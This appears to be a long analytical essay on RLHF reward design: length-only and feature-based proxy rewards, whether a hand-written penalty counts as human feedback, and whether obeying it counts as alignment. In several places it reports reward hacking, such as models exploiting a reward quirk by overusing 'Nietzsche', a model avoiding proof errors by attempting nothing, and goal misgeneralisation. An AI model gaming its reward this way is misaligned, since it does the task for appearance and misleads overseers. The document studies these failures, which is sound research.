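Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, took the reward model out of RLHF altogether. They trained Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, using PPO and a KL penalty as usual, but with this reward:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length in tokens. If L is 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The score does not depend on the question or on what the answer says.

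They compared this with ordinary reward models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, the preferences were synthetic, and a language model had produced the better and worse answers from different prompts. The table gives each method's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

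| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula came within two percentage points of the learned reward on every dataset. Length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers did worse than the formula-trained model's answers, which were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

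The researchers trace the result to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with people's choices 61.5% of the time, while a rule of always picking the longer answer agreed 55.7% of the time. The reward model's scores also had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

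The judges were 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, so the experiment doesn't show that people were equally happy with both models. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers. Only WebGPT's reward model was fitted to comparisons that people had made for that purpose. The result therefore supports the claim that these reward models had learned little beyond length more strongly than the claim that human feedback contains little else.

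Singhal and colleagues also tried adding a written penalty for length to the learned reward. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward. On RLCD the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. They had more success on Stack by removing some of the comparisons in which the longer answer won, so that length no longer predicted the choice. Answers fell from 257 tokens to 148, and the model beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But after the same change on RLCD, the model won only 44% of comparisons, so correcting the data wasn't reliably better than penalising length.

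### Rebuilding the reward from simple features

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, asked what a formula needs besides length. They started with length and added features until training on the formula also steadily raised the score from StarlingRM-34B, a strong reward model. They used it as the "gold" model, as Gao and his co-authors had used theirs.

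For open-ended questions, Kim and Seo's final formula multiplies three numbers: the answer's length in hundreds of words, the share of its three-word sequences that are distinct, and its relevance to the question as measured by a search model. A 200-word answer with 90% distinct sequences and a relevance of 0.8 would score 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. For questions with a definite answer, the formula rewards similarity to a reference answer instead of length. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and its labels matched Kim and Seo's on about 83 of the 100 questions they checked.

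They trained for up to 5,000 steps and compared the formula's score with the gold score every 500 steps. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they always rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The columns are the two training datasets.

| Formula | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length and repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
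| Length, repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula, with two question types | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When the reward measured only length, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, and presume that a length reward works only at the start. But Singhal and colleagues also used a different formula, in which the reward falls once an answer passes the target length. Kim and Seo's reward keeps rising with length, so padding an answer always increases it.

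The full formula performed fairly well compared with learned rewards. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged the answers, it raised the win rate of the model trained on Anthropic-HH from 15.9% to 23.4%. Two weaker reward models reached about 19%, and two stronger ones reached 28.0% and 29.1%. On AlpacaFarm, the gold reward model gave a higher win rate than the formula, 44.0% against 37.2%, but it halved the trained model's score on a separate set of language tasks, from 34.9 to 17.3, while the formula left that score unchanged.

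Kim and Seo present the formula as a baseline that needs no dataset of human comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage needs none, but their Anthropic-HH model had first been fine-tuned on 161,000 answers marked as preferred in the Anthropic-HH dataset. The gold model was trained on AI feedback, so agreement with it doesn't establish agreement with people. Kim and Seo limit their claims to general helpfulness. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward picks the better of two answers, the formula was right 59.5% of the time and the gold model 85.1%.

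Lambert recalls in lecture slides that RLHF had a reputation around 2023 as "just style transfer", meaning it changed tone, formatting and length without adding any ability. These two studies support a narrower version of that view, for the reward models and helpfulness tests of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats the underlying problem more generally, comparing the best possible policies for a proxy reward and for the gold reward. It finds that the harm from using the proxy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The length experiments partly fit this result. Removing the KL penalty eliminated nearly all of the improvement on RLCD and about half on WebGPT, but made almost no difference on Stack.

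### Is a constant penalty ever called RLHF?

Searches of research papers and technical blogs found no clear case of researchers training an agent on a constant penalty alone and calling it RLHF. The usage may still exist in tutorials, student projects or conversation. It would conflict with the standard account, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines RLHF as replacing hand-written rewards with learned preference models. Tennant and colleagues don't use the name for their −3 penalty, and Li and Shi call their method for penalising forbidden actions RLVP. Pandit and colleagues do use the name in CS-RLHF, but their method learns from human labels.

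The closest case to a fixed penalty is the fixed bonus in the blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*. The post describes a hypothetical philosophy student who asks classmates to rate a chatbot's answers. The classmates belong to a Nietzsche society, so the reward model learns to overrate any answer that mentions him. In the actual experiment, no one rated anything. The author used a ready-made program that scores how positive a text is, usually between −0.5 and 0.5, and altered it to give 1.0 to any text containing "Nietzsche". The post calls the fifty small language models trained on this reward "conventional RLHF agents". They used the word in 85% of their outputs, and a modified algorithm reduced this to 26%. If the author had set the value to −1.0, the experiment would have tested a constant penalty under the name of RLHF, although the rest of the reward would still have come from the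 sentiment program.

Other work uses some of the same terms for different setups. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person, includes a "preference reward" for how the person likes to be touched. Part of it is a penalty for each new contact after the first, which teaches the robot to scratch steadily instead of poking. The designers chose the simulated person's preferences and their weights. Together, the preference terms make up 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step.

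*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a "three-stage RLHF system" whose reward combines fixed checks run by a program with a learned preference score and a KL penalty. A driving study, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), separates fixed rules from preference learning more strictly. Its simulator adds a cost of 1 for each time step the car is in a collision, but the method with "RLHF" in its name has no access to that cost during training.

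In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of AI literacy, people play the part of the model. During the "RLHF phase", they see two answers with a ranking attributed to a reward model and have to select the higher-ranked one, so the preference is fixed in advance. Small projects can still use human judgement. *DIY RLHF*, an implementation that one person can run from start to finish, includes a labelling interface and a reward model trained on the labels.

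### From a toy agent to a model trained on human judgements

Experiments with toy agents are most informative about the training algorithm, which can be the same whether the reward is written by hand or learned. The models that learned to repeat "Nietzsche" show that a language model can find and exploit an isolated error in its reward. A reward model fitted to human choices could contain a similar error, which training could also exploit. The experiment can't show how common these errors are, and its author expects real reward models to differ from human preferences in more complicated ways.

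Findings about how well a penalty works are harder to carry over to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's book, contrasts the standard agent, which starts with a random policy, with the language model in RLHF, which starts from extensive earlier training. A random agent tries the forbidden action often and is soon penalised, but a language model may rarely try it. Suppose a model gives a forbidden kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples eight answers to each prompt. Fewer than 1% of prompts will then produce anything to penalise, and the model could finish training with the habit almost intact.

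A fixed penalty and a learned reward model can also fail in different ways, because only the reward model has to generalise from examples. A toy agent learning to avoid a −3 penalty is not evidence that a reward model would recognise the same misconduct. If the agent finds a gap in the written condition for the penalty, that doesn't show that human raters would have missed the behaviour.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained language models on scores from another model that simulated users' feedback. Some simulated users gave feedback close to the true reward, while others approved of answers that pleased them at the time but harmed them later. Earlier safety training made models less harmful in some environments and more harmful in others, depending on how the researchers had designed the environment.

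Testing a method on human data as well as simulated labels gives firmer evidence. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on the strength of each preference as well as which answer won. In its simulations, a clearer difference in true reward produces a faster response. The method made reward models more accurate on both human and simulated datasets, but the test of whether it also improves policies used only simulated labels.

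## Does a hand-written penalty count as human feedback?

Tennant and colleagues chose the −3 penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma run, so in that sense it came from people. Most definitions of RLHF require more than a person choosing the penalty. But researchers differ on what counts as human feedback, and some treat writing a reward as the same kind of human choice as a rater's.

### How researchers define and use the term

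*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning from human feedback "instead of relying on an engineered reward function". A hand-written penalty is a small engineered reward function, so this definition excludes it. The survey adds that in RLHF a person defines the objective and keeps refining it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer specifies it ahead of time.

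Elsewhere the survey uses a broader notion of feedback that includes numerical scores, corrections, advice on which action to take and comments in ordinary language, as well as comparisons. It describes a type of feedback as a kind of interaction in which a person conveys information about their preferences. Taken alone, that description could cover a designer who types −3 into a program. But Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to feedback that people give interactively while the agent learns, so they leave out methods that only copy demonstrations. That limit would also exclude a penalty written before training.

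Researchers don't agree on these definitions. "RLHF" began as another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons and rankings. Christiano and colleagues used the older name in their 2017 paper, which other researchers now cite as a founding work of RLHF. "RLHF" later came to cover more kinds of feedback.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes ordinary reinforcement learning from RLHF by whether the learner observes its reward directly or someone must first infer it from people's comparisons. The Prisoner's Dilemma model received the −3 penalty directly, so that run was ordinary reinforcement learning by Rawat's criterion.

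In practice, people use the term more loosely than either definition allows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's book, calls preference data the engine of RLHF, but observes that many teams adopting RLHF omit human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. It also explains how to turn a written rule into preference data. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks for the poem without that rule. The developer pairs both poems with the first prompt and marks the one that follows the rule as the chosen answer, without anyone comparing them.

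Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) use the term more broadly still in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They had language models label moral claims as true or false by searching for labels that predicted one another and didn't conflict. They then fitted a reward model to such labels and used it to train a chatbot. They conclude that developers could use such reward models "with RLHF" without extra human-labelled data.

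Yet in reviewing earlier research, Alizadeh and colleagues state that several methods, including RLHF and the value-encoding reward functions of Tennant and colleagues, all ultimately depend on human-labelled data or on language models that simulate it. This is wrong about Tennant and colleagues' reward functions, which used no human labels and were presented as a way to do without preference data.

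Tennant's description is the accurate one, since neither people nor models labelled anything to produce the −3. The team's starting model had presumably learned from human-labelled data at Google, but Alizadeh and colleagues were writing about what the reward signal is based on. The −3 fits better under their own category of "top-down" methods, which encode explicit rules, than under "bottom-up" methods, which learn from large collections of people's moral judgements. *MoralReason* likewise describes the work of Tennant and colleagues as a set of distinct reward functions.

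On a more charitable reading, Alizadeh and colleagues mean only that the values in a written reward come from people. That is true, but the points in a video game also come from people, and few researchers would call training an agent on the game score RLHF.

### Writing a reward as a human choice

A better argument for counting a penalty as feedback comes from research on how machines can learn what people want from their behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose one formula that treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices. A rater comparing two clips chooses one of the behaviours shown. Someone who switches a robot off chooses for it to stop rather than carry on. A designer who writes a reward chooses it from all the rewards they could have written.

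The formula needs a set of options and a way to link each option to something the robot does. For a written reward, the linked behaviour is what the robot does in the training environment under that reward. The better this behaviour is by the person's true standards, the more likely the person is to choose the option:

P(c | r) = e^(β · r(c)) / Σ e^(β · r(c′))

Here c is the chosen option, r(c) is the true value of the behaviour it leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option and is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also called β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model that RLHF uses for comparisons, so a designer's choice and a rater's choice have the same mathematical form.

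A learner can then work backwards from the choice to the reward using Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

where P(r) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to the reward r before it saw the choice.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their formula with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. They don't put numbers on the example, but suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10, the short path over the rug costs 1 and the detour around it costs 2. Walking on the rug either does no harm or does harm worth 2 points. The true values are then:

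| | Short path over the rug | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Rug is harmless to walk on | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Walking on it does 2 points of harm | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The designer can leave the rug out of the reward, which sends the robot over it, or add a penalty large enough to send the robot round. With β = 1, the probability that the designer adds the penalty is

if walking on the rug is harmless: e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁹) ≈ 0.27

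if it does harm: e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁷) ≈ 0.73

If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing the penalty raises the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

A rater who watched both routes and preferred the detour would have raised the probability by the same amount, because the rater and the designer choose between the same two behaviours. In this simple case, a written penalty provides as much evidence as one comparison. A penalty and an independent comparison that agrees with it would together raise the probability to 0.88. A penalty from a more reliable designer is stronger evidence, and with β = 3 it alone would raise the probability to 0.95.

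Jeon and colleagues took this treatment of written rewards from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), *Inverse Reward Design*, who argue that a written reward is evidence of what the designer wants, not a definition of it. They also argue that a robot should interpret the reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she had no reason to think about it.

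The rug example gives the same result if the training room contains no rug. The robot then behaves identically with or without the penalty, so the designer's choice gives no evidence about whether walking on a rug does harm, and the probability of harm stays at 0.5. A missing penalty is therefore no evidence that something absent from training is safe. A cautious robot could take the detour until it had more information.

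Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. One robot maximised the written reward literally. Others inferred a range of rewards that Alice might have intended and planned for the worst of them. These robots entered the lava less often, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. All the robots did worse when the terrain first had to be sorted into the three familiar types, because lava could then be mistaken for the target.

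These results support the method more than they support its model of human designers, because no one played the part of Alice. The researchers set some of the written rewards themselves and picked others at random. They left studies with people and models of designers who make systematic mistakes for future work. They also note that the robot's caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

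*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes inverse reward design among the ways people can guide a learning agent. It describes a procedure that starts from a written reward and then queries the user about situations where the system is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested such queries as a next step. These queries bring the method much closer to what Kaufmann and colleagues call RLHF, because a person keeps refining the objective.

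### What ordinary training does with a penalty

The training described earlier makes no inference of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, PPO received a reward of −3 after a betrayal and made betrayal less likely. It did not estimate how strongly Tennant and colleagues objected to betrayal, or which situations they had considered when they wrote the rule.

RLHF infers a reward from people's choices when developers fit the reward model. Jeon and colleagues count this as an approximate version of their own method. The policy then maximises the fitted reward just as literally as it would a hand-written one. Penalty training lacks the earlier inference from people's choices.

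Even if the designer is perfectly reliable, the formula doesn't support taking the penalty literally. Suppose the harm from walking on the rug is an unknown amount h, and β is so large that the designer never makes a mistake. The penalty then implies that the detour, worth 8, is at least as good as the short path, worth 9 − h, so h is at least 1. Penalties of 3 and 30 would both send the robot round the rug, so either one would support only this conclusion.

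Training that takes the penalty literally treats 3 and 30 as different measurements of the harm. If the robot moves to a room where the detour lowers its reward by 11, a penalty of 3 makes crossing the rug the better choice, because crossing lowers its reward by 4 in total. A penalty of 30 makes the detour better. A learner that treated the penalty as evidence would know only that the harm is at least 1, and would have reason to ask before choosing a route.

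Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about spoken instructions. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model that avoided errors in its Lean proofs by attempting nothing satisfied its penalty in the same literal way.

The argument from reward-rational choice therefore applies to a learner that treats the penalty as evidence about what the designer wants. It doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma model or the other penalty-trained models described so far, which optimised the number itself. For these models, the penalty at most contained information about people's preferences that training didn't use as evidence.

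The formula has weaknesses even as an account of what a penalty conveys, because its answer depends on which options the designer is assumed to have considered. If the rug's designer chose between no penalty, a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 30, seeing the penalty of 3 raises the probability of harm only to 0.67, although a penalty of 30 would lead to the same behaviour. Preference models had the same problem with the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Jeon and colleagues accept that guessing the options is risky. There is less to guess with a rater, whose options are at least on record.

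The formula can also fail to account for things that a designer has plainly written. If Alice had included a penalty of 100 for lava while training on a map with none, the robot would have behaved the same in training as it would without the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot should then treat the rewards with and without the penalty as equally likely, whichever one she wrote, even though anyone who read her code would conclude that she objected to lava.

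The approach is also very broad. Jeon and colleagues extend it to the state in which people leave a room, since shoes lined up at the entrance suggest that someone cares about tidiness. If every trace of a preference counts as human feedback, the term covers the shoes as well as the penalty and no longer distinguishes RLHF from other methods. Jeon and colleagues didn't set out to define RLHF, and their formula is better suited to combining several kinds of evidence than to deciding which of them count as human feedback.

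A designer may not want a penalty to count as evidence, because other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the designer's penalty has raised the probability of harm to 0.73, and two users then say they prefer the short path. If each of their choices carries the same weight as the designer's, the probability drops to 0.27 and the robot starts crossing the rug. That may be acceptable when only a rug is at risk, but Jeon and colleagues warn that adapting to users takes control away from designers, which might suit a home robot but not a self-driving car, where designers may need to set some constraints in advance. For example, a penalty for collisions is supposed to hold whatever the passengers prefer.

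Jeon and colleagues also suggest that people reveal something by how they choose to give feedback. A designer who writes a prohibition when they could have collected comparisons may be indicating that it shouldn't be weighed against users' tastes. In that case, "instruction" describes the penalty better than "feedback".

### Judging in advance and judging outputs

A penalty written in advance also differs from a set of ratings in how many judgements it contains, who makes them, what that person has seen and when the judgements can change.

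A hand-written penalty records a single decision, far less data than the 900 comparisons used for the simulated backflip. In theory, trust in the designer can make up for the difference. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot acts as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, so increasing β, which represents that trust, has the same effect as adding data. But any mistake the designer made appears in every one of those imagined demonstrations, whereas the random errors of separate raters tend to cancel out.

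The number of judgements is a poor test of whether something is human feedback, because designers can supply more than one and a single rule can cover many cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards by treating each as an observation. The paper reports that this was less work for designers and led to better performance. In the single-rule case, the same −3 applied to every betrayal in training, while raters would have had to judge betrayals one by one and might have disagreed about some.

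What the person was judging matters more. A rater responds to an actual output, including features no one predicted, while a designer responds to a description of outputs that may or may not occur. A designer can therefore forbid something too rare to appear in a sample of outputs, but Alice can't object to lava until someone tells her about it. "Feedback" ordinarily means a response to something that has already happened, and a penalty written before the first training run isn't a response to anything the model did.

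A large group of raters doesn't automatically speak for the public either. Rawat argues that if a developer pools labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model reflects a hidden rule for combining their preferences rather than the preferences of society. Raters can still disagree with the developer, and the data will show it, whereas Tennant and colleagues' reward could not reflect anyone's view that betrayal was sometimes justified.

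Timing separates a hand-written penalty from human feedback less clearly than Kaufmann and colleagues' definition suggests. They include continuing refinement in RLHF, but in the standard method for language models, as Rawat describes it, the reward model stays frozen while PPO trains the policy. During that stage a learned reward is as fixed as a written one, and developers can revise either between runs. Lambert's book describes vendors delivering comparisons in weekly batches and mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Tennant and colleagues tried three penalties for illegal answers and kept the one that worked best with their other settings.

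That last case seems to have a person in the loop, because the researchers saw what training produced and changed the objective. On a generous view, any designer who edits a reward after watching a model misbehave is giving feedback. If so, the feedback is the edit, and a penalty that no one revises contains none. The designer also sets the new number directly, whereas new comparisons change a learned reward only through fitting, which may produce a result no one on the team expected.

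On balance, the reason not to call a hand-written penalty human feedback is that no one's judgement of the model's outputs determined the reward. The objection doesn't depend on the penalty being fixed or coming from one person. It agrees with the main definitions and explains why CS-RLHF, which learned from people's judgements of answers, has a fair claim to its name despite its hand-set coefficient.

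### When a person hands out the penalty

A hand-written penalty is hardest to distinguish from human feedback when a person delivers rewards and punishments live. Suppose a researcher had watched the Prisoner's Dilemma games and typed −3 after every betrayal. The training algorithm would have received the same numbers at the same moments as it did from the program, and produced the same model. Yet these scores would count as human feedback on Kaufmann and colleagues' list, which includes numerical scores and simple verdicts of good or bad.

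In some of the earliest research on learning from human feedback, a person scored the agent's behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two such methods, TAMER and COACH, which interpret the score rather than simply adding it to the reward. TAMER treats it as an estimate of the total reward the action will lead to if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

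Kaufmann and colleagues mostly leave such methods out of their survey, and in one passage they distinguish RLHF from more direct ways of involving a person. They give practical reasons for the move to indirect feedback. With direct feedback, someone has to score the agent at least once per episode, the agent has to wait for the score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, a person would have had to watch 5,000 moves over 1,000 episodes of five rounds.

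A person's scores also change in a way that a written penalty doesn't. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they saw:

P(punish) = e^(β · r(expected)) / (e^(β · r(expected)) + e^(β · r(actual)))

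Suppose that walking on the rug does harm, so that the short path is worth 7 and the detour 8, and again let β be 1. A trainer who expects the detour will punish the robot for crossing the rug 73% of the time. If the robot performs badly enough that the trainer expects a route worth only 6, the trainer will punish the same crossing 27% of the time and reward it otherwise. An algorithm that took these scores literally would start to treat crossing the rug as good. By contrast, the program in the Prisoner's Dilemma run subtracted 3 for every betrayal.

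This inconsistency is a drawback, but a researcher at the keyboard can also make exceptions that the program can't. They could decide not to type −3 for a defection that the rule's author hadn't thought of, such as one that followed a garbled prompt. A researcher ordered to apply the rule without exception loses that freedom and does the program's job by hand. The scores would still be human feedback in the sense that a person typed them, but all the judgement in them would have come from whoever wrote the rule.

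## Does obeying a written penalty count as alignment?

A model can be aligned without learning from human feedback, so the origin of the −3 penalty doesn't determine whether a model that obeys it is aligned. Tennant and colleagues call training on such rewards "a promising general solution" for aligning agents with human values, and their penalty-trained model almost entirely stopped betraying cooperators. That is enough to call it aligned only if alignment requires nothing more than keeping a rule.

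### Judging a model by what it does

The most direct argument for calling the model aligned is that alignment concerns what a system does. The other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is equally safe from betrayal whether the model learned to cooperate from thousands of raters or from one line of code. AI laboratories commonly use "alignment" in this sense, calling a model aligned if it behaves as its developer intends.

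If the reward is the only statement of what the developer intends, the argument is too broad, because it makes "aligned" mean no more than "successfully trained". Any agent that maximises its reward would then count as aligned, including the model trained on game points, which learned to defect almost every time.

One possible answer is that the reward must also express a human value, but this rules out very little. People value winning games, and the prompt asked for the highest possible score. Even a reward that expresses a moral value can leave out most of what people care about. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, give this reward for equality:

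equality reward = 1 − |own points − opponent's points| / (own points + opponent's points)

Most people care about fairness, and the formula measures a kind of it. But it gives the top score of 1 both when the players cooperate and get 3 points each and when they defect and get 1 each. An agent trained on it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A reward's source doesn't determine whether the resulting behaviour is aligned. But claiming that a model behaves as intended requires describing the intention separately from the reward and then comparing the two. The rule states the intention exactly if the −3 was meant to convey "do not betray someone who has just cooperated", but covers only a small part of it if the intention was "be a trustworthy partner".

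### Values that people can read

Tennant and colleagues also argue that written rewards are more transparent. They call the values in RLHF "implicit, opaque", because a reward model infers them from people's choices and no one states them. A developer has to test a reward model on many answers to find out what it favours, whereas anyone can read what the Prisoner's Dilemma reward penalises, object to it and count the violations.

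This is an advantage, but it makes only the reward transparent. The trained model's internal numbers are as hard to interpret after training on a fixed penalty of −3 as after RLHF. The utilitarian model, for example, kept cooperating even in the game where its reward favoured defecting, so someone predicting its behaviour from the reward would have been wrong.

A written rule also gives no guidance outside its condition. The model's two possible moves and the opponent's two possible previous moves make four combinations, and the rule penalises one and treats the other three alike. If the players could talk, the rule would not penalise the model for lying, making threats, or goading its opponent into defecting first so that it could defect without a penalty. Raters who read such a conversation could object to the goading even if nobody had anticipated it.

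The rule also puts the designers' judgement in place of the judgement of the people it affects. In the game, these are the opponent and whoever asked the model for the highest score. Transparency allows them to see and contest the rule, but it doesn't give them a say in choosing it. Tennant and colleagues criticise RLHF for relying on potentially unrepresentative samples of raters, but their own rule reflects the judgement of three researchers, which is an even smaller sample. *Hybrid Approaches* deliberately leaves open who should choose an agent's values and treats the values as interchangeable, so a designer could use the same method, with equal transparency, to reward betrayal.

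### Preferences as a poor target

A third argument treats the lack of preference data as a strength. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the "preferentist" approach to alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the three assumptions they attribute to it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. If these assumptions are wrong, a method that doesn't use preferences may lack nothing essential.

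*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a preference ranks A above B without recording why. A rater might prefer a refusal because the request was dangerous or because the refusal was short. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. The −3 rule has an advantage here, because a model can't satisfy it by changing its users' tastes.

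But some of these criticisms apply equally to a fixed penalty. A penalty of −3 doesn't include the reasons it was chosen either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticizes current methods for treating preferences as homogeneous and static, and a fixed penalty is more static than any dataset that developers keep adding to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards, meaning standards for what a system ought to do. They want "all relevant stakeholders" to negotiate and agree on these standards, rather than have a designer's preferences decide them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes an existing method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which public deliberation supplies a model's written principles. A team could turn a principle chosen this way into a penalty, and would then have a stronger case for calling obedience to it alignment than if the team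 had made up the same penalty itself.

"Do not defect against a cooperator" might well pass such a test, since many people would accept it as a basic rule of fair dealing. Agreeing on the rule would not settle how large the penalty for breaking it should be. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of 3 deters betrayal when it gains 1 point but not when it gains 25. Two people could endorse the rule and still disagree about whether it should apply in the second case.

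*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on the work of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. On its reading, a labeller who compares two answers is judging how well each meets certain criteria in that context, not reporting the eventual users' true preferences. RLHF would then already align models with normative standards. That would make RLHF more like a written penalty, because both train a model on a standard of conduct. But raters apply the standard to actual answers, while the designer of a written penalty has to state it in advance.

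*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations and not with human flaws, also rejects preferences as a target, but warns that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. It argues that a non-negotiable "objective floor" should come first, even though this would overrule many preferences that people actually have. A hand-written prohibition is a natural way to express such a floor. But the proposal supports only prohibitions that belong in the floor, and someone would have to show that a particular penalty does.

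### Rules from above and learning from below

A version of this dispute has run for longer in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral behaviour into machines. Wendell Wallach and his co-authors distinguished top-down methods, where experts state the principles in advance, from bottom-up methods, where a machine learns them from experience. *Hybrid Approaches* places RLHF at the bottom-up end because nobody states the moral principle that the raters' choices are supposed to reflect.

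Top-down rules are easy to oversee, but they are hard to word and may conflict. Tennant and colleagues illustrate this with an Isaac Asimov story about a robot that has to obey fixed laws. Moving in either direction makes the robot more likely to break one law or another, so it stays where it is and leaves its human colleagues in danger. Ranking the laws would help only if people agreed on the ranking. Bottom-up learning can pick up preferences that no one knows how to write down. For example, RLHF has made language models less toxic without anyone defining toxicity for every possible sentence. But bottom-up learning needs a lot of data, offers no guarantees and can lead to reward hacking.

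Tennant and colleagues recommend hybrids, which combine stated principles with learning. They describe four, which differ in how much the designers fix:

- A supervisor program written in formal logic removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If no action fully complies, it offers a more relaxed set.
- An agent that starts with no knowledge of the game learns from a moral reward, such as a penalty for betraying a cooperator.
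- A language model learns from the same kind of moral reward.
- In Constitutional AI, language models apply the written principles during training.

On this view, the −3 penalty is only partly top-down, because the designers wrote the principle but the model had to learn by trial and error how to act on it. This makes the approach more flexible, since a trained model produces some response even in situations the rule's author never considered. But it loses the supervisor's main advantage, because a penalty makes a forbidden action less likely without ruling it out.

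An agent whose supervisor lets it choose only permitted actions obeys perfectly, even if it would take a forbidden action as soon as the supervisor was switched off. If obedience were all that alignment required, this agent would be the best aligned of the four. Most people would say that the supervisor makes the agent safe to use, but would hesitate to say that the agent shares anyone's values.

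### Holding a value or avoiding a penalty

The same doubt applies to a model trained on a penalty. A model that has learned to treat cooperators fairly gets the same reward in training as one that has learned only to avoid a particular penalised move. The algorithm adjusts the model according to its reward alone, so we can't tell from a perfect training score which of the two it has produced. We can't tell from a high reward-model score either, so the objection counts against RLHF as much as against a written penalty.

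Tennant and colleagues hope that explicit rewards will help with goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Writing the reward down makes a mismatch easier to recognise, because it gives a clear standard to compare the behaviour with, but it doesn't prevent one. For example, the utilitarian model developed a habit of always cooperating even though its reward was fully explicit.

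The team also tested its models on three prompts with no payoffs. One contained only an instruction to choose "action3" or "action4", another added that the model was playing a game, and a third also included the other player's last move. Once the prompt mentioned a game, most models chose one of the two actions more than 80% of the time. The penalty-trained model very often chose "action3", which had meant cooperating in the earlier tests. When the other player's last move was "action3", the penalty-trained model chose "action3" more often than chance, while the model trained on game points chose "action4" more often than chance.

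Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model might be extending moral values to any situation that resembles a game. But nothing in these prompts gave the actions a meaning, so the model may simply have been choosing the lower number, as it may have done in the earlier tests.

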